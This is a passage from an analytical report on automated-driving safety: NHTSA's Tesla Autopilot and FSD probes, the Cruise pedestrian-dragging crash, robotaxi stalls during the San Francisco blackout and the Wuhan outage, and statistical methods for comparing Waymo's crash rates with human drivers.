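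Delivering the update was easier than showing that it worked. NHTSA opened a recall query on the day it closed the engineering analysis. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, which fell into the same three groups as before. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and a driver could easily reverse it. Koopman, quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, accused Tesla of trying "to do the least possible remedy".

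Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is a little over four a month, compared with about 18 a month in the year to August 2023, for which the agency had counted 216 crashes of the same types. Taken at face value, that would be a large improvement, but the 20 come from a preliminary review, and crashes on slippery roads vary with the season. The query's outcome does not appear to be public, and Tesla's first reply was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024).

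NHTSA engineers also covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the update. They found no difference in when driver warnings began. With the camera blocked, the car has to infer attention from the steering wheel, and a hand resting on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

Other makers' systems have not done much better in tests. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems. Its criteria included whether a car detected a driver looking away, how quickly it escalated its warnings and what it did if the driver never responded. It rated eleven systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. A poor rating does not mean that a system crashes often. In a separate study, the institute followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The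 drivers did not become more attentive, but their warnings escalated much less often after the first week because they had learned how little they needed to do to prevent it.

Ford's BlueCruise shows that monitoring drivers with a camera doesn't fully solve the problem of supervision. The system allows hands-free driving on selected highways while the camera checks that the driver is watching the road. In February and March 2024, two Fords using it hit stationary cars at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis of about 129,000 vehicles. The agency said Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above, to avoid braking for false alarms. A driver who has seen it slow for moving traffic could easily be unaware of this limit.

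### When the driver has no time

Better monitoring helps only if an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. That is less certain for Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. It turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights, but it is still Level 2. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, after 58 incidents in which the cars had broken traffic laws. Fourteen were crashes, and 23 people were hurt. A year earlier, a driver in Houston had complained to the agency that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals" (Carrier Management, 2025).

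NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that ran red lights, entered lanes of oncoming traffic or went straight from turn-only lanes. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car first came to a complete stop. This is hard for a driver to supervise, because a car waiting at a red light is doing what it should. If it then accelerates at a moderate 2 m/s², it travels 4 meters in two seconds and 9 meters in three, which at many intersections puts it in the path of cross traffic. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there.

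The agency is therefore asking whether some of FSD's maneuvers leave the driver no chance to supervise. Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December 2025, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) demanded a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until February 23 to provide some of the answers. Electrek still listed the investigation as open in March, alongside the one into low visibility, and the agency does not appear to have upgraded or closed it since.

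The same concern arises when the supervisor is outside the car. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets an owner use a phone to bring an empty car across a parking lot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the owner could not react in time because the car was too close to something or out of sight.

The clearest example of a late handover is a crash in China's Anhui province on the night of March 29, 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 was using driver assistance at 116 km/h on an expressway where roadworks had closed its lane. By Xiaomi's account, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h two to four seconds after the warning, killing three people.

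At 116 km/h, a car covers between 64 and 129 meters in two to four seconds. Stopping takes about 106 meters, including one second to react:

32 m + 32.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 32 m + 74 m = 106 m

Even an alert driver could not have stopped with only two seconds to react, but one who braked hard at once might have stopped with four. The driver responded quickly, so a system that only checked for attention would probably have detected no problem in those last seconds.

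Drivers cope with many of the automation's errors. NHTSA investigated Teslas that braked suddenly at speed with nothing in front of them and closed the investigation, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it added that it had not ruled out a defect. An unnecessary slowdown is much easier to correct than a sudden turn into oncoming traffic, because the car stays in its lane and the driver has time to press the accelerator.

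### Crashes with the system on, and crashes because of it

Tesla filed 236 reports of crashes involving its driver assistance for July 2026, up from 135 for March (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Four of the July crashes killed seven people in all. In one, in Maryland, a Tesla turning left failed to yield to an oncoming motorcycle, and three people died. Lambert has matched other reports to local news, including a New Jersey crash (*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026) and an August crash in which a car crossed a median and hit an SUV head-on (Lambert, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

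These reports show that the system was in use, but not that it caused the crash. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and the monthly totals would rise if people drove more miles with the system on. In NHTSA's earlier review of 956 crashes, about a quarter were another vehicle's fault, were unrelated to Autopilot, or happened without Autopilot fully on.

A crash in Katy, Texas, shows that automation can be in use before a crash without causing it. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). It had been, but NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the car's data showed the driver had overridden FSD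 by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The police charged the driver with manslaughter.

A simple count of crashes with FSD engaged would make this one look like a software failure. The data strongly suggest that it happened because the driver pressed the pedal, but NTSB has not yet determined why the driver did so or the probable cause. Its final report is due one to two years after the crash, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

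Early accounts of crashes had been wrong before. After a fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, in 2021, local officials said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB later examined the steering wheel and recorded data and found that the seat had been occupied.

### Who is responsible for foreseeable inattention

According to Insurance Journal (2024), Tesla says that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel. This position is partly reasonable, because drivers choose when to turn the system on, receive warnings, and can override it at any moment. Some work hard to defeat the checks. Stricter monitoring may also lead people who find the warnings annoying to switch off a feature that would have helped them.

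Investigators reply that a maker has to design for the drivers it will actually have. NHTSA wrote of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. The maker's obligation holds even when the driver is at fault, just as an engineer adds a backup for a component known to fail often.

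The disagreement is partly about what a maker could reasonably do about inattention. Competing systems had stronger checks, and Tesla added some of its own once the agency pressed it, so makers had options between warning the driver and removing the feature. This makes the investigators' position more convincing, though the poor test results across the industry suggest that stronger checks only partly solve the problem.

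In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla owed more than $240 million in compensatory and punitive damages. It said it would appeal, PBS reported, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. As in Katy, the driver had overridden the system, so an override does not by itself clear the maker in court.

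### How well each community foresaw this

The first fatal case became public on June 30, 2016, which leaves few eligible texts.

| Community | Best text before that date | Grade | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | Casner, Hutchins and Norman, May 2016 | 3 | Central |
| Safety engineering | Koopman and Wagner, April 2016 | 1 | Central, but about cars with no driver |
| Machine learning safety | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 1 | In passing |
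| Industry and standards | None | 0 | – |

Casner, Hutchins and Norman earn the 3 because they described a driver whose attention has drifted and who gets a second or two to take over, which an engineer could test with volunteers in a simulator. A 2 would also be defensible because they did not specify a road or an obstacle. They were applying a well-established finding from psychology and aviation to a new product, and had to guess less than researchers trying to predict how neural networks would fail.

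Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki's remark on complacency came too late to count, as did the 2019 industry documents. Amodei and colleagues score 1 for noting that some decisions are too urgent to refer to a human, but the machine learning papers score 0 on driver attention itself. A car built around Varshney's reject option would detect that it could not handle a situation and hand control to the driver, which is roughly what the Xiaomi did.

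## Stopping safely, remote help and failures across a fleet

When driver assistance reaches its limits, it hands control back to the driver. A robotaxi usually has no human driver on board, so it stops, and it may ask for help from staff hundreds of miles away. Both measures work most of the time. But in 2023 a robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street while trying to reach a better place to stop, and large numbers of robotaxis have since stalled at once in San Francisco and Wuhan.

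### The assumption that a stopped car is safe

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the remaining risk need not be minimal. The name encourages people to assume that a stopped car is safe. A stopped car can't run into anyone, and it is hardly in the way at a curb, but other drivers can hit it in a freeway lane, and outside a fire station it can delay help for people miles away.

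In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, in a way that a human driver would not, has arguably not reached Level 4.

Koopman and Wagner pointed out in 2016 that cruise control can switch off when it fails, but a driverless car has to be fail-operational and keep driving until it can stop somewhere safe. In 2019, *Safety First for Automated Driving* added degraded modes, in which a car with a fault keeps driving with reduced performance. These texts mostly considered one car at a time. The 2004 taxonomy already included the term "common-mode failure" for similar errors that make several components fail together, but the short agenda papers did not apply it to hundreds of cars running the same software in one city.

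### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After their light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman assembled the following timeline from an investigation commissioned by Cruise that included an engineering review.

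| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
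| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide. The robotaxi therefore drove on beside a developing crash without slowing. According to the engineering review, it could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. A rough check supports this:

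8.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 4.8 m needed, about 6.6 m available

That leaves about a fifth of a second for the brakes to respond, so the margin was thin.

The stop itself was correct. After a collision, Cruise's Collision Detection Subsystem determined whether the car would stay put or pull out of traffic, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. On October 2 it misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and triggered a pullover. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

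The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one of the front wheels spin, and a check for wheel slip eventually stopped the car. Without that check, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

### Why a sensible rule did harm

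Most drivers should pull over after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane could cause another crash. But pulling over is safe only if the driver knows where everybody is. Cruise's software had lost track of a pedestrian who had been a few feet away, and it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. The engineering review concluded that an alert human would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

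Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, and could see and hear what had happened. In a shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The staff would have needed a few more seconds to understand the scene, but a short delay on a street with a 25 mph limit is a minor drawback after hitting something that might be a person.

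Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system in November 2023, under number 23E-086. It said the car would have remained stationary with the new software. Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did by February 2026, would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks. The engineering review found no broken hardware or software, so the conventional search for a malfunction would have missed the problem.

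Other companies still have to make the same choice. Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from staff, but they do not always move at once. According to NTSB, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph, hit a child and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb. The child had minor injuries. After the Cruise crash, by contrast, a bystander called 911, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

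### In the way of emergency crews

Cruise had been under pressure to keep its cars from blocking the road. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had filed about 55 reports of driverless cars straying into fire and emergency scenes, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). The department first called these "Unusual Occurrence" reports and renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports in June.

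City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists cars that blocked crews on their way to an emergency, obstructed fire stations, intruded on operations, and hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. The city had received almost 600 reports of incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, and thought this was probably a fraction of the total. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose their own counts. The department does not appear to have published a later figure, so we can't tell whether the rate per mile has improved.

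The problem continued after Cruise. Body camera video released in 2026 shows a deputy constable in Dallas County having to drive an empty Waymo car that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded that their makers fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

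Most of this harm does not appear in crash statistics. If a stalled car holds up an ambulance, nobody has to file a crash report, even though someone could die because of the delay. A company judged mainly on collisions therefore has little reason to count how often its cars get in the way. Pressure to keep streets clear can also make the cars more dangerous, since a company may respond by having them move sooner after a collision. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced Cruise's design.

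### How remote assistance works

A Waymo car can request help even when it could continue on its own. The company's software sends the request to an available agent certified for that kind of request. The agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to await a request from another car. Nobody watches a particular car continuously. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers.

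Agents handle anything from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and talks to the police. Waymo's agents may not steer, and its cars can reject their advice. Zoox's arrangements are similar. Tesla's staff have more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph.

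Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty if each car needs help only once a day. But all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request help, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how close the agents are to being overloaded.

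### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars stayed at intersections until an answer came. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

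Waymo later reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so they stopped about twice each on average (The Voice of San Francisco). San Francisco's county transportation authority wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stoppages for the number of cars.

City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo described these incidents to a state regulator as a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled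 robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)), which is accurate as a count but does not convey how serious the delays were.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate because the software generated the requests. Asking for confirmation at a dark signal is cautious for a single car, and becomes dangerous only when hundreds of cars do it at once and share the same staff.

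### A worked example of the overload

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 600 cars and 20 remote staff. Each answer takes one staff member 30 seconds, so together they can give 40 answers a minute. A car that requests help stands still until it receives an answer.

On an ordinary evening, each car drives for 30 minutes between questions to the staff. The staff receive about 20 questions a minute from the fleet, half of what they can handle, and about 10 cars are stopped at any moment.

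Then the power fails, and each car now drives for only 10 minutes between questions. The staff can't keep up, so the rate of answers sets the pace for the whole fleet:

600 cars ÷ 40 answers per minute = 15 minutes between one answer and the next for each car

15 minutes − 10 minutes of driving = 5 minutes standing still

600 × 5/15 = 200 cars standing still at any moment

Cars need help three times as often, yet twenty times as many are stationary. If blocked streets also make the scenes harder to judge, the staff get slower just as the questions pile up. Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

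| Situation | Staff | Time per answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 20 | 30 seconds | About 10 |
| Power cut | 20 | 30 seconds | 200 |
| Power cut, slower answers | 20 | 60 seconds | 400 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 40 | 30 seconds | About 30 |

Doubling the staff nearly solves the problem in this example, but the extra staff would be idle most of the year. Reducing the number of requests for confirmation also works. Waymo took this approach after the outage by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This carries a risk, since some of the confirmations presumably prevented mistakes.

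The arithmetic also doesn't account for where the cars are. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Answering questions in the order they arrive could use up staff time on cars that are still blocked.

### When the connection fails

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

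One passenger's car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road and left the main carriageway only after the car's emergency system responded. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. A trip that normally took 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause about half an hour after the passenger began trying to reach customer service.

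Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the most likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a problem with cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop" in the cars. Baidu had not commented on the cause a month later, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), so these explanations remain informed guesses. China stopped issuing new permits in April and has since started issuing them again in some cities (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*).

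If Zhu is right, the cars could probably still sense the road and steer. In that case, the failure was partly one of design, because the cars responded to the loss of a distant computer by stopping where they were. Waymo and Zoox both say their cars can find a place to pull over without a connection. The San Francisco incident did not test this claim, because by Waymo's account the staff were overloaded but could still be reached.

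### When the answer is wrong

On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This preliminary report does not yet give a probable cause.

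This happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing its school bus software fix. Correcting how the car ranks its goals could not have helped much here, because the car had received the answer that there was no active school bus signal to obey. At least one of the incidents behind NHTSA's recall query therefore seems to involve a different fault from the one Waymo's recall addressed.

Markey's office took the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. A slow connection is unlikely to explain much, because the bus was stopped with its stop arms out and Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centers.

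The point about bad advice is stronger. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer when it asked because its own perception was uncertain. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but this would double the staff time per question and make an overload more likely. It could also have the car wait whenever it suspects a stop arm, though this would cause some pointless delays.

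### How well the agendas foresaw these failures

Unsafe stops get a foresight grade of 2. Koopman and Wagner made fail-operational design one of their five main points and explained why it was needed, but they did not describe a road scene like those in San Francisco or Wuhan. The dragging gets a 1. McAllister and colleagues' warning about perception errors covers the misread collision in general terms, but the agendas did not warn that a car could injure someone during a maneuver meant to make a crash scene safer.

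Errors by remote staff get a grade of 0 because Varshney's reject option does not address what happens if the person who decides is wrong. Overload gets a 1 because Amodei and colleagues' problem of scalable oversight starts from the fact that human attention is scarce. However, they were mainly concerned with training a system, not with answering its questions in traffic.

Fleet-wide stoppage gets a 0, though this score is less certain for the long industry documents than for the short papers. The best warning came later, from city officials. In August 2023, after ten Cruise cars had stalled together in the North Beach neighborhood, the City & County of San Francisco (2023) urged NHTSA to investigate how driverless fleets would perform in power outages. That October, a presentation by SFCTA (2023) listed "electricity outages affecting traffic signals" among its concerns about major events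 and disasters. This warning would earn a 3 if it were eligible, since an engineer could have built a test from it, and Waymo had 26 months to do so before the blackout.

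## Proving that a driving system is safe enough

A company could have every fault described so far and its cars could still crash less often than human drivers do. Finding out requires dividing crashes by miles driven, and in April 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how many miles that would take.

### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the standard to beat. They began with the easiest case, in which the test cars never have a fatal crash. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. Then

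chance of n miles without a death = (1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

A clean run is impressive only if cars no better than human drivers would probably not have managed it. To claim a rate below F with confidence C, the tester needs this chance to be no higher than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

and at 95% confidence

n = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

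Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than human drivers, allowing for some crashes. The distance depends heavily on how much better the cars are. The top row of the table is theirs, and the bottom row applies an exact version of the same test to a much safer fleet. Both rows use 95% confidence and give the fleet at least an 80% chance of passing.

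| True rate compared with human drivers | Miles needed for injuries | Miles needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 161 million | 11 billion |
| 80% lower | About 8 million | About 580 million |

Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Road testing therefore could not prove that the cars were safe enough before they went into service, at least in terms of deaths.

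Engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody could confirm by testing that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again.

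A fleet of more than 100 cars could cover the required distance sooner. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list calculated in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size is already a deployment, so this approach can't prove safety beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues made a better objection in 2019, which was that the RAND calculation ignores what was known about a car before its first test mile. In another post to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had worked on an analysis of this kind argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without "abundant precautions", so the useful question is how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence.

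Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is either good (0.2 deaths per 100 million miles) or bad (2 deaths), and that it has driven 50 million miles without a death. A good car would do this 90% of the time and a bad one 37%. An engineer who was 50% sure beforehand that the car was good should now be 71% sure, and one who was 90% sure should now be 96% sure. The first engineer would need about 164 million miles without a death to be 95% sure. Prior evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but design reviews, simulation and a safety case have to justify the 90%. According to the agendas, engineers did not yet know how to make a convincing safety case for learned software.

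### Test cars in California

The first large body of road data looked alarming. California required companies to report collisions and disengagements (handovers of control from the software to the test driver). In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analyzed the reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which covered 144 cars, 1.1 million miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. They estimated that the test cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. They traced 64% of disengagements to machine learning, with about 44% due to perception and 20% to planning.

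These figures describe prototypes from a decade ago, and the accident comparison was weak even then. The 4,000 figure comes from one company, GM Cruise, which had 14 accidents in about 10,000 miles. Banerjee and colleagues estimated its accident rate indirectly, from the typical car's disengagements per mile and the number of disengagements per accident. Dividing Cruise's accidents by its miles gives about 700 times the human rate, and the same calculation for Waymo gives 12 times rather than their estimate of 21. Two of the four companies in the comparison had only one accident each.

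The human figure, one accident per 500,000 miles, came from crashes on highways and freeways, while companies had to report any collision involving their test cars on any road. More than 80% of the test cars' collisions happened at a relative speed below 10 mph, and none caused a serious injury.

The 64% figure is more useful as a rough guide to where the problems were. But the researchers had to sort the disengagements by key phrases in the companies' short notes. From Volkswagen's notes, they attributed 83% of its disengagements to the computer system and only 3% to machine learning, a split that may reflect the company's logging as much as its cars' faults.

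Disengagements are an unreliable substitute for crashes as a measure of danger, although there are far more of them. If they measured danger, companies should have had roughly similar numbers of disengagements per accident, but Waymo had 18 and the parts supplier Delphi had 572. Each company decided what counted as a technology failure, and Bosch and GM Cruise labeled all their disengagements as planned tests. A cautious test driver who takes over early adds to the count. A company can lower its count by choosing easier streets, or by encouraging drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure also can't be used once there is no driver in the car to take over.

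### The driverless record

Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and has published its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crashes per mile. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo covered the first 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. In the journal version, Waymo's rate was 80% below the human benchmark for injury crashes and 55% below it for police-reported crashes. The newest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is also by Waymo researchers and extends this work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

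Waymo now updates the results on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
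| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the size of that reduction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99% if we treat the human rate as known. Rear-end crashes have fallen least, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). For *Rise of the machines*, which they have submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgment.

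Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's car was hit from behind 13 times and hit the car in front twice. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether the rates differed.

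The comparison depends heavily on which crashes the researchers chose to count. They counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate. The two rates would have been equal if they had counted 203, but it is hard to believe that they wrongly left out 139 crashes.

### Disputes about the comparison

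Human benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for injuries not reported to the police and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure has no such allowance and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both approaches are defensible. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower than even the lower benchmark, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of the reduction much more than its direction.

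Comparisons can also make a company look worse than it is. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo reports that the national rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a company's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate will make the company look nearly twice as bad as it should.

Streetsblog (2026) objected that the average driver is too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even without that mileage, we can apply a harsh test. In the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol, distraction and fatigue were factors in 41%, 10% and 2.5% of fatal crashes. If we remove 53.5% of human crashes and none of the miles, Waymo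 still has 89% fewer serious-injury crashes, but only 32% fewer police-reportable ones by the IIHS count. This probably removes too many crashes, because the factors overlap and are more common in fatal crashes than in minor ones.

The mix of roads is a more serious limit. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven few freeway miles without a driver, so it excludes the closed freeway lanes that led to California's ban. Waymo also hasn't driven in appreciable snow and can't yet adjust the comparison for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. A crash rate also omits incidents that don't end in a collision, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a school bus.

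Company authorship is less of a concern because Waymo publishes its mileage and the report numbers of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, although they still rely on the company's data. Mileage errors alone would eliminate the IIHS result only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

The written crash accounts are less reliable. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify reports from every American operator of automated driving systems. The operators write these accounts themselves. The recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified 7 of these from the text alone. The IIHS researchers also worked from these accounts, although they read the texts themselves.

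Jang avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This is consistent with Waymo's finding that intersection crashes have fallen most, but it doesn't show that driverless cars crash less often.

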